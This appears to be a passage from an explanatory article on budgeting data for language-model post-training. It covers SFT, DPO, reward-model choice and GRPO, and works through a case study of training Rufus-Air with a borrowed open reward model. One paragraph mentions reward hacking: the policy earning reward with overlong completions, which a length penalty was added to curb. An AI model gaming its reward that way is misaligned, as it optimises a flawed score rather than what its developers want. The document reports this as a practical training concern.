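To train Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues commissioned no human labels and used Skywork's existing 8-billion-parameter reward model in the last of eight training stages. The policy wrote completions to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, the reward model scored them, and the policy trained on those scores with GRPO. The stage ran on eight nodes of eight GPUs, plus one for the reward model.

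| Arena-Hard v2 | Before the RLHF stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

In the same run, scores on the maths and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

A new human label for each of those prompts would have cost about $51,000 in total, at $0.67 per label. The team also didn't need good completions from the dataset, because the policy trained only on its own. HH-RLHF's chosen completions averaged −4.2 on the Skywork model's scale, and its rejected ones averaged −8.4. With DPO, the policy would have trained directly on these poor completions.

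The open reward model limited which prompts Chang and colleagues could use. They tried HelpSteer3, whose tasks are more varied, but the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model couldn't score those tasks reliably. It also couldn't detect whether completions satisfied complex constraints, so they left out instruction-following and agent prompts. Even HH-RLHF harmed coding and instruction following until they removed defective examples.

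A team that borrows a reward model also inherits its developers' judgements and mistakes. Chang and colleagues added a length penalty to stop the policy from earning reward with overlong completions, but they might not have noticed a less obvious bias, especially if Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in their Arena-Hard tests, shared it. Their final creative-writing score is still below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, the official model built on the same base. It isn't clear that the reward model is the cause, since the score was much lower before RLHF, but the team hasn't tried one tuned for style.

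### Where to spend first

If the starting model is weak and can't yet answer in the required form, the budget should go first to written examples. Raghavendra and colleagues' results favour using all the examples for SFT when there are fewer than 1,000 in total. With a larger budget, spending about a tenth on SFT is a reasonable start, and most of the rest can go to preference training. A developer with access to a much stronger model should also try SFT on that model's completions alone, which matched preference training in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

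A developer with no stronger teacher can sample several completions from the policy and use a reward model to pick the chosen and rejected ones. Xiao and colleagues got good results by taking the best of a large pool as chosen and the worst of only five as rejected. Pairs from weaker models are cheaper still, but the evidence on them conflicts. Geng and colleagues matched a strong dataset with such pairs, while Curci and colleagues gained almost nothing from pairs written by two models. A small trial with completions from several models, including safety tests, is worth running before generating a full dataset.

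If training uses only DPO, most of the money should go to the chosen completions, which affected Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results much more than the rejected ones did. Selecting the best of several samples requires a good reward model, so part of the data budget should pay for testing the reward model in best-of-N sampling. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that moderate random label error does limited harm, so it is better to have human labellers check for systematic bias than correct every mistake.

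For online reinforcement learning, the reward model should be the first priority. As in Chang and colleagues' work, an existing open one may be enough if a short training run, judged independently, shows improvement on the developer's own prompts. Four samples per prompt is a sensible starting point. For reasoning tasks, a larger reward model is probably the next thing to pay for. New labels should include pairs generated by the policy, since these made the reward model better at judging the policy's completions in Razin and colleagues' experiments.
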